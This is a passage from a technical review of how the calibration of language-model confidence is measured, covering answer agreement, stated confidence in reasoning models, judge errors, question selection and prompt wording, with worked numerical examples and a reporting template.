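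For answer consistency, higher agreement between responses went with higher accuracy on both multiple-choice and numerical questions, and the reliability diagrams followed the diagonal fairly well. Müller and colleagues suggest that agreement still predicts accuracy because it compares independent responses, while the other methods take their confidence from a single response. They did not test this explanation.

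They did test whether the result depended on which language model judged correctness. Three judges agreed on 97.7% of 10,000 responses from Llama 3.3 70B to MMLU questions. This is reassuring for MMLU, but judging is harder on SciBench, where answers have units and the judge has to decide which ones are equivalent.

### Why the results for agreement differ

Nakkiran and colleagues tested long reasoning on mathematics and found that it broke calibration. Müller and colleagues, however, describe their own result as extending that work, which they say covered only short answers to single-step questions. The two papers therefore need reconciling.

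One difference between the studies is the models they tested. Müller and colleagues have no results for base models, so their experiment doesn't contradict the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in those models. Both groups tested tuned models on GSM8K, but many of the models in the newer study are stronger. If nearly all of a stronger model's responses to an easy problem agree and are right, the model has little room to be underconfident.

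A second difference is whether the confidence is in a verdict on one option or in the answer to the whole question. Judging each option separately makes a model look more accurate than it is at answering questions. Suppose a question has four options and C is right, but the model judges B correct and the others incorrect. Its verdicts on B and C are wrong, but those on A and D are right. A model that always chooses one option, and chooses the right one on half the questions, therefore gets 75% of its verdicts right. If its confidence is always 1, its calibration error is 0.25 for verdicts and 0.50 for answers.

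Having only two possible verdicts also constrains the reliability diagram. If ten verdicts on an option split eight to two, the eight have confidence 0.8, the two have confidence 0.2, and exactly one group is right. So if majorities of eight are right 70% of the time, minorities of two are right 30% of the time. When the verdicts split five to five, half of them are right whatever the model knows, so confidence 0.5 is always perfectly calibrated.

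Müller and colleagues mainly summarize the four methods with a correlation. For each model and dataset, they correlate each bin's confidence with the fraction of its responses that were right, giving every non-empty bin the same weight. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, which need not be the diagonal.

Consider a model whose majority verdict is right 60% of the time, however large the majority is.

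| Confidence | Fraction right |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 |

The correlation across the ten bins is 0.90, although the size of the majority does not predict whether it is right. If 90% of the verdicts come from unanimous sets of ten, the calibration error is at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

Numerical answers don't have this symmetry, but the correlation can still be high when the model is underconfident. Suppose that on every problem seven responses give the right number, each with confidence 0.7, and three give different wrong numbers, each with confidence 0.1. With only these two confidence levels, the correlation is exactly 1. But the responses at 0.7 are always right and those at 0.1 are always wrong, so the calibration error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.24. Scoring only the plurality answer, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, would give an error of 0.30.

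Müller and colleagues also provide reliability diagrams for each model and dataset and separate plots of ECE and AUROC, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the correlation alone. But the forced symmetry still affects the diagrams, and 595,000 of the 685,000 responses are verdicts on multiple-choice options.

The experiment is good evidence that agreement is more useful than the other three methods for tuned models, but weaker evidence that an answer with a share of 0.7 is right 70% of the time. To estimate that accuracy on multiple-choice questions, one should let the model choose among all the options, sample several traces, and score the plurality answer.

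The paper also defines the score in two slightly different ways. Its formula counts how many of the other nine responses agree, so a response that agrees with none of them gets a confidence of 0. The text and plots use the share of all ten, including the response itself, so the same response gets 0.1. The examples here follow the second definition. Testers should state which one they use, since a mapping fitted to one will be slightly wrong for the other.

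### Confidence that reasoning models write

Measuring agreement requires several traces, which takes a lot of compute when each one has thousands of tokens. Asking the model for a number requires only one. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested this on four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They asked each model to give, with its answer, a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer was correct.

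The questions came from ARC-Challenge, five subjects in MMLU, GPQA, StrategyQA (questions that need several unstated steps) and SimpleQA. Calibration was good on ARC-Challenge and MMLU and much worse on the other three. The models usually wrote confidences above 85%, even when they were wrong. Claude was the best calibrated overall and Gemini the worst.

High confidence looks like good calibration when a test is easy. If an overconfident model states the same confidence for every answer, its calibration error falls as its accuracy rises, with a correlation of −1. Across five datasets, Mei and colleagues found a correlation of −1 for Gemini, almost as strong a correlation for DeepSeek and o3-mini, and −0.69 for Claude. Five datasets are too few for the exact values to be reliable, but they suggest that most of these models barely adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the questions.

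Mei and colleagues also tried four prompts, including one that asked for five guesses with a confidence for each. On average, the choice of prompt made little difference, whereas asking for several guesses had greatly improved GPT-3.5's calibration in tests by Tian and colleagues. Mei and colleagues suggest that elaborate prompts help ordinary models by making them reason, which reasoning models do anyway.

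### Longer reasoning

Mei and colleagues then varied how much Claude and o3-mini could reason, using low, medium and high settings. Their abstract describes reasoning models as becoming more overconfident with deeper reasoning. Averaged over the datasets, however, both accuracy and calibration improved. The effect depended on whether the extra reasoning helped the models answer:

- **GPQA:** going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%.
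- **StrategyQA:** neither changed much.
- **SimpleQA:** accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose by much more.

If the GPQA figures are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen by about five points, less than their accuracy did. On SimpleQA, confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and a model that never learned a fact probably can't work it out by thinking longer.

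On questions that a model got wrong at every setting, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude from the low to the high setting. Accuracy on these questions is 0 by definition, so the calibration error is the model's average confidence in its wrong answers.

This worrying result shows that the additional reasoning did not, on average, make the models less confident in their wrong answers. It doesn't establish that calibration got worse, because confidence in right answers may also have risen, and even a perfectly calibrated model is confident in some wrong answers. If such a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.8 each, 20 of them are wrong, and its average confidence in those 20 is 0.8.

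More reasoning also reduced the share of responses in the required format, particularly on GPQA. Excluding the responses that didn't follow the format could make the high-reasoning setting look better or worse than it is, depending on whether they would have been right.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that longer reasoning made calibration worse, but they studied a different event. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The reports label many statements as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers removed the label from each statement and asked models to predict it.

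The event here is a match between the model's label and the experts' label. The model doesn't forecast whether its own answer is right or give a probability that its label is correct, so a standard calibration error can't be calculated. Lacombe and colleagues instead report accuracy and bias, where bias is the average difference between the predicted and true labels on a scale from 0 ("low") to 3 ("very high").

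| Model | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 89.3% | +0.030 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | +0.066 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, best thinking budget | 45.0% | +0.265 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (no reasoning) | 45.0% | +0.230 |
| GPT-4o (no reasoning) | 44.0% | +0.283 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1% | −0.001 |
| Gemma 2B | 33.9% | +0.010 |

A positive bias means that the model overestimates how certain experts are. A model can have a bias near 0 and still be inaccurate. Gemma 2B has almost no bias because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out, but it is right only a third of the time, compared with a quarter for random guessing.

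Lacombe and colleagues tested the effect of longer reasoning by changing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget, the limit on how many tokens it can use to reason. Beyond a modest budget, more thinking improved accuracy little or not at all and then reduced it, while the model's labels became more confident. They ran the same test on 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

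The evidence on budgets comes from one model. The standard error is about 2.9 percentage points for an accuracy of 45% on 300 climate statements, so small drops in accuracy could be noise.

Lacombe and colleagues conclude from the result with search that access to information matters more than reasoning. That may be right, but the climate reports are public and print the confidence label after each statement, so a model with search could find the label without assessing any evidence.

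Yoon and colleagues also studied written confidence in 2025 and concluded in favour of reasoning models, as the title *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* suggests. The results of Mei and colleagues are compatible with this, because a reasoning model may be better calibrated than a model that doesn't reason and still become worse calibrated on some questions with a larger budget.

Higher accuracy alone shrinks an overconfident model's calibration error, even if the model is no better at telling which of its answers are right. Comparisons of reasoning and ordinary models therefore need a measure of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, such as AUROC, or questions on which both kinds of model are equally accurate.

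Lacombe and colleagues' results don't conflict with either paper, because predicting an expert panel's label is a different task. A model could accurately judge its own answers and still be unable to predict how certain climate scientists are about rainfall in a particular region.

### Asking the model to criticize its reasoning

Mei and colleagues also tried to improve written confidence without any training. The model first answers a question and gives a confidence. A new session then receives the reasoning from the first one and gives an updated confidence in the original answer, without proposing another answer. The researchers compared three instructions for the second session:

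- **Low:** reason about how uncertain the answer is, given the earlier reasoning and confidence.
- **Medium:** look for flaws in the earlier reasoning, with the earlier confidence still visible.
- **High:** look for flaws, without seeing the earlier confidence.

The experiment used GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA and three of the models, leaving out Gemini. On average, the low version made calibration slightly worse and the other two improved it. The improvement was largest on SimpleQA, where the models had been most overconfident.

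Medium and high criticism helped DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini but made Claude more overconfident, nearly doubling the share of its confidences between 0.90 and 0.95. Claude had been the best calibrated model, so applying the method without checking its effect would have worsened the confidences that needed the least correction.

Lowering an overconfident model's confidence will improve its calibration, even if the second session finds no real mistakes. The StrategyQA results are consistent with some of this effect, since the high version slightly increased calibration error on these easier questions. Comparing AUROC before and after the second session would show whether the criticism identified wrong answers.

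### Training for calibrated final answers

Developers can also train a model so that its confidence after reasoning matches its accuracy. The training method depends on whether confidence is measured by a number the model writes or by agreement among its answers.

The CALIBER results of Finlay and colleagues show that such training can work for confidence written as a number on problems like those in the training data, but it left both models badly overconfident on SimpleQA.

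*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* trains agreement, which changes how often the model gives each answer. The form of the reward matters, and a simplified case shows why.

Take the earlier example in which answer A is right on 60 of 100 similar questions and answer B on the rest, so that a reward for right answers alone pushes the model to answer A every time. Now suppose the reward is 1 minus the squared difference between A's share of the answers, q, and the outcome, which is 1 if A is right and 0 if not. The average reward is

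1 − 0.6(1 − q)² − 0.4q²

The expected reward is highest at q = 0.6, where agreement equals the chance that A is right. Unlike the log loss in base-model training, the reward depends only on final answers, so it still applies when a long reasoning trace precedes each one.

In practice, the trainer has to estimate q from a few sampled answers. Random variation in the sampled share lowers the average reward by q(1 − q)/M, where M is the number of answers per question, and this penalty is smaller when the answers agree more. The best q therefore rises to

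q = (1.2 − 1/M) / (2 − 2/M)

which is 0.61 with ten answers and 0.63 with four. With only two answers it is 0.70, so a trainer who economizes on samples would teach the model to be overconfident.

Calibrated agreement also makes a single sampled answer less accurate than the plurality answer, as on the Canberra questions. Here one sample is right 52% of the time, while a model that always answers A is right 60% of the time. Training agreement therefore suits applications that can generate many traces per question. An application that generates only one does better with a model that always gives its best answer and states 0.6 confidence in it.

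## Checking a claim that a model is calibrated

Researchers who call a model calibrated may mean any of the events and confidences described so far. To find out what the claim amounts to, a reader can ask six questions in order:

1. Which event does the confidence forecast?
2. How did the researchers obtain the confidence?
3. Which answer did they score?
4. Who or what judged whether that answer was right?
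5. Which questions did they use?
6. What temperature and prompt did they use?

The answers to the first three questions have to match. Suppose a researcher measures confidence as the share of samples that give the most common answer, but scores a separate greedy answer. The two answers differ on a tenth of the test questions, where the most common answer is right 60% of the time and the greedy answer 20%. Measured accuracy is then 4 percentage points lower than the accuracy of the most common answer, so a calibrated model looks overconfident.

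### Errors by the judge

In most tests with open questions, a language model decides whether an answer matches the reference. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has confidence 0.9 in every answer, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The measured accuracy is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

so the model looks overconfident by 0.04. Errors like these pull every measured accuracy towards 50%. At confidence 0.1, a calibrated model would appear to be right 14% of the time and look underconfident. They can also flatter a model. If it gives confidence 0.14 to answers that are right only 10% of the time, the judge's errors make it look perfect.

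If r is the fraction of right answers that the judge rejects and f the fraction of wrong answers that it accepts, the tester can recover the true accuracy from the measured one:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − f) / (1 − r − f)

Here that gives (0.86 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.90. Estimating r and f requires hand-graded answers, both right and wrong. A random sample of 200 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time contains only about 20 wrong ones, which is too few to estimate f well.

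An error rate of 5% is realistic for a model used as a judge. Xia and colleagues used GPT-4o as their judge and had two people grade 200 of the answers it had graded. GPT-4o agreed with one person on 93% of them and with the other on 90%, and the two people agreed with each other on 93%. Where the two people agreed, GPT-4o's grade matched theirs 94.6% of the time.

Judges do better when the questions are easy to grade. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, whose questions each have one short answer. They read 100 responses that their ChatGPT grader had marked correct, 100 marked incorrect and 100 marked not attempted, and disagreed with its grade on only two of the 300.

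The reference answers can be wrong too. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions and traced 2.8% of the results to real faults, such as reputable websites that gave different dates. A model that knew every fact would score about 97%, and a justified confidence of 0.99 would look slightly too high. The true rate of faults may be higher. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found noisy and incorrect labels in the benchmark and built a replacement, SimpleQA Verified, with 1,000 questions and a revised grading prompt. Calibration results on the two versions are not directly comparable.

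Müller and colleagues used only multiple-choice and numerical questions because, with a less certain judge of open-ended answers, they could not have separated the model's miscalibration from the judge's mistakes. Their results therefore provide little evidence about calibration on answers that are hard to grade, where people may most want reliable confidence estimates.

### The choice of questions

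Test writers often keep only questions that existing models get wrong. A question qualified for SimpleQA only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was incorrect. This kind of selection can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model has confidence 0.8 on 100 questions and is right on 80. If the selection removes 40 of the questions it got right and none it got wrong, the model is right on 40 of the remaining 60, or 67%, so its confidence is 0.13 too high on those questions. The SimpleQA questions were also hard for Anthropic's Claude models, so the selection probably affected other companies' models as well.

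Refusals also change which questions a calibration measurement covers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not attempt 35% of the SimpleQA questions. It was right on 44.5% of those it attempted and on 28.9% of the whole set. A confidence of 0.445 on every question would be calibrated for the attempted questions and about 0.16 too high for the whole set.

A mixed dataset can hide opposite errors in its parts, because such errors cancel in the ECE when they fall in the same bin, though not when they fall in different bins. Suppose a test has 500 history questions and 500 arithmetic questions, and the model gives confidence 0.7 to every answer. It is right on 60% of the history questions and 80% of the arithmetic ones. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so the ECE is zero, even though the model is overconfident on history and underconfident on arithmetic.

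| Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| Arithmetic | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Both together | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

A model can look calibrated on a mix of subjects even if its confidence on history questions is always 0.1 too high. If the bins are the same throughout, the pooled ECE is at most the size-weighted average of the parts' ECEs, so pooling can hide miscalibration but can't create it. For example, after reasoning, the tuned models of Nakkiran and colleagues were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on competition problems, so a mixture of the two sets could have looked better calibrated than either one.

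The remedy is to report the parts separately, but small parts give noisy diagrams. About 15% of SimpleQA's answers are numbers, or some 660 questions. Split evenly over 15 bins, that is 44 per bin, and the measured accuracy of a bin near 50% has a standard error of 0.075. The difference between average confidence and accuracy over all 660 has a standard error of about 0.02, which is small enough to have exposed the errors in the table. Testers should choose the parts before they see the results, because if they try twenty, at least one will probably look bad by chance.

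### Temperature and wording

Temperature can determine whether confidence based on repeated sampling is well or poorly calibrated. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, a temperature fitted to each model generally gave better calibration on trivia and search questions than fixed temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0. Müller and colleagues used one temperature throughout, so their favourable result for agreement among answers applies to that setting.

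The wording of the prompt matters as well. Xia and colleagues, whose study first appeared in January 2026, tested this with ten confidence methods and 11 models on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. They kept each question fixed and worded the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". The models used greedy decoding, so any change came from the wording. The researchers then computed

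robustness = 1 − (average standard deviation of the confidence across wordings)

using only the wordings that led to the same answer as the default one. A score of 1 means that the confidence never moved.

| Method | SciQ | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| P(IK) probe after the question | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
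| P(True) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| String probability | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probe after the answer | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Most of these scores look reassuring, but an average can hide large changes on a few questions. When asked which electrode oxidation occurs at, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly answered "the anode" under all ten wordings. Its P(True) was 1.00 for five wordings and 0.00 for the other five. If P(True) varied this much on one question in ten and stayed constant on the rest, its robustness would still be 0.95.

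The score also leaves out cases where rewording changed the answer. On PopQA, only 64% of the wordings (counting the default) gave the default answer, compared with 88% on TriviaQA, so a user who rephrases a hard question may see a bigger change than the table suggests. The study did not cover agreement among sampled answers, so it provides no evidence that semantic confidence is stable under rewording.

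In a separate test, Xia and colleagues varied how they asked for a confidence but kept the instruction to answer the same. They tried three numerical scales, the words "probability", "confidence" and "certainty", and two lists of phrases such as "highly likely". The robustness of verbalized confidence fell from 0.986 to 0.913, so the typical spread grew from about 0.01 to 0.09, which is enough to move an answer into a neighbouring bin on a diagram with 15 bins. Some of the spread comes from converting phrases into numbers, since the highest phrase, "almost certain", counts as 0.95. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had more trouble than larger ones.

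A tester can run the calibration test with each of several reasonable prompts and report the range of results. Reporting only the prompt with the lowest error would make the model look better calibrated than it is, unless the tester chose that prompt using a separate set of questions.

### A low ECE with no information

Suppose a model writes 0.98 after every answer and is right 97% of the time. Its ECE is 0.01, which most people would call excellent. But among 1,000 answers, the 30 wrong ones have the same confidence as the 970 right ones, so a user can't use it to decide which answers to check.

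Müller and colleagues warn that a polarized model's ECE looks small whenever the model's narrow range of scores happens to be close to its accuracy. They therefore publish a reliability diagram with each ECE and mark the number of cases in every bin.

Choosing a method by ECE alone can select a score that hardly separates right answers from wrong ones, as the comparison by Xia and colleagues shows. One of their ten methods computes a score from the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Averaged over the models, it had the lowest ECE on SciQ, 0.02, but an AUROC of only 0.55, barely better than random order. The probe after the answer had an ECE of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.75.

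Testers can guard against this by reporting AUROC and by comparing the model's Brier score with that of a constant forecast. A forecast that always equals the overall accuracy a has a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is 0.0291 for a = 0.97. The model that always writes 0.98 scores 0.0292, so its confidence forecasts no better than the constant does.

### Noise in the bins

A diagram with few questions per bin can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. With 1,000 questions in 15 bins of equal size, each bin has about 67 questions. If the true accuracy in a bin is 50%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

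√(0.5 × 0.5 / 67) ≈ 0.06

and a point 0.1 away from the diagonal is unremarkable. The standard error is smaller near the ends of the scale, at about 0.04 for an accuracy of 90%.

Noise also raises the ECE, because absolute values turn random errors in either direction into positive gaps. If a perfectly calibrated model's confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, its measured ECE will average about 0.04 with 1,000 questions and 15 bins, and about 0.012 with 10,000 questions. A tester can work out the figure to expect for any test:

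1. For each question, make up an outcome that is right with probability equal to the model's confidence.
2. Compute the ECE from these made-up outcomes.
3. Repeat 1,000 times and see where the real ECE falls among the results.

If the real ECE is no larger than most of the simulated ones, the test has not detected any miscalibration. With few questions, this is weak evidence that the model is calibrated, because the test could miss even fairly large errors.

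Responses to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Müller and colleagues collected 10,000 responses from almost every model on each multiple-choice dataset, but these came from 250 questions, so the noise is much larger than 10,000 independent cases would give. Anyone who estimates the noise by resampling should draw whole questions, with all their responses. Separately, having few samples per question biases the top share upwards.

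### Two curves for the same models

Wei and colleagues measured the calibration of four OpenAI models on SimpleQA in two ways. OpenAI has since superseded these 2024 models, but the result still shows how much a calibration claim depends on the choice of confidence. For the first measurement, the researchers asked the models for a best guess and a confidence between 0% and 100%, then plotted accuracy against this stated confidence in 15 intervals of equal width. For the second, they asked each question 100 times at temperature 1, grouped identical answers and used the share of the most frequent one as the confidence. They sorted these shares into 30 bins with equal numbers of questions.

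OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) found that accuracy rose with stated confidence but was well below it for all the models. It calls this rise reassuring but concludes that the models consistently overstate their confidence. Accuracy also rose with how often a model gave the same answer when asked a question repeatedly, and for the reasoning model o1-preview the two were roughly equal. By both measures, o1-preview was better calibrated than the smaller o1-mini, and GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini.

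So the claim that o1-preview is calibrated was roughly true of how often it repeated an answer, but false of the percentage it wrote. An application that showed users the written percentage would have misled them, even though counting repeated answers across 100 samples from the same model would have given a fairly accurate figure.

The frequency curve also calls for caution. The researchers grouped answers by exact match, but the grader was more lenient. For example, it accepts "124k" when the reference is "120k". If a model answers that question "120k" 50 times, "124k" 30 times and "200k" 20 times, its top answer has a share of 0.50, but the grader would mark 80 of its 100 answers right. Exact-match grouping lowers the measured confidence, while choosing questions that models get wrong lowers the accuracy. The close match for o1-preview may be partly due to these two effects cancelling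 out.

The data company Scale AI later repeated the stated-confidence test on newer models with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. It used a similar prompt but a different error measure, which squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% |
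| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% |

All four models were badly overconfident, though o3 much less so than o1. The table also allows a quick check of the reported errors. Like ECE, this calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, but for o4-mini the gap is 59 points and the reported error is 57. The errors for o1 and o3-mini are also too small. The columns probably cover slightly different sets of answers, which doesn't change the conclusion but would matter in a close comparison.

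### A reporting template

The template below covers the six questions and the common errors. The right-hand column fills it in for the frequency curve of o1-preview.

| Item | SimpleQA, o1-preview, October 2024 |
|---|---|
| Event | The most frequent answer to the question is correct |
| Confidence | That answer's share of 100 responses |
| Grouping | Exact string match |
| Answer scored | The most frequent string |
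| Judge | Presumably the benchmark's ChatGPT grader, which disagreed with human readers on 2 of 300 responses |
| Questions | 4,326 short factual questions, selected to be hard for OpenAI's models; about 3% have faults |
| Refusals | Treatment in the curve not stated |
| Temperature | 1 |
| Prompt | One wording, asking for a best guess and a confidence |
| Calibration | Accuracy roughly equal to frequency; a plot with 30 equal-sized bins, no ECE |
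| Noise | Standard error of about 0.04 for a bin near 50% (calculated from 144 questions per bin) |
| Ranking | Accuracy rises with frequency; no AUROC |
| Separate parts | No calibration results by topic or type of answer |
| Claim this supports | On SimpleQA, o1-preview's most frequent answer was right about as often as it appeared among 100 samples at temperature 1 |
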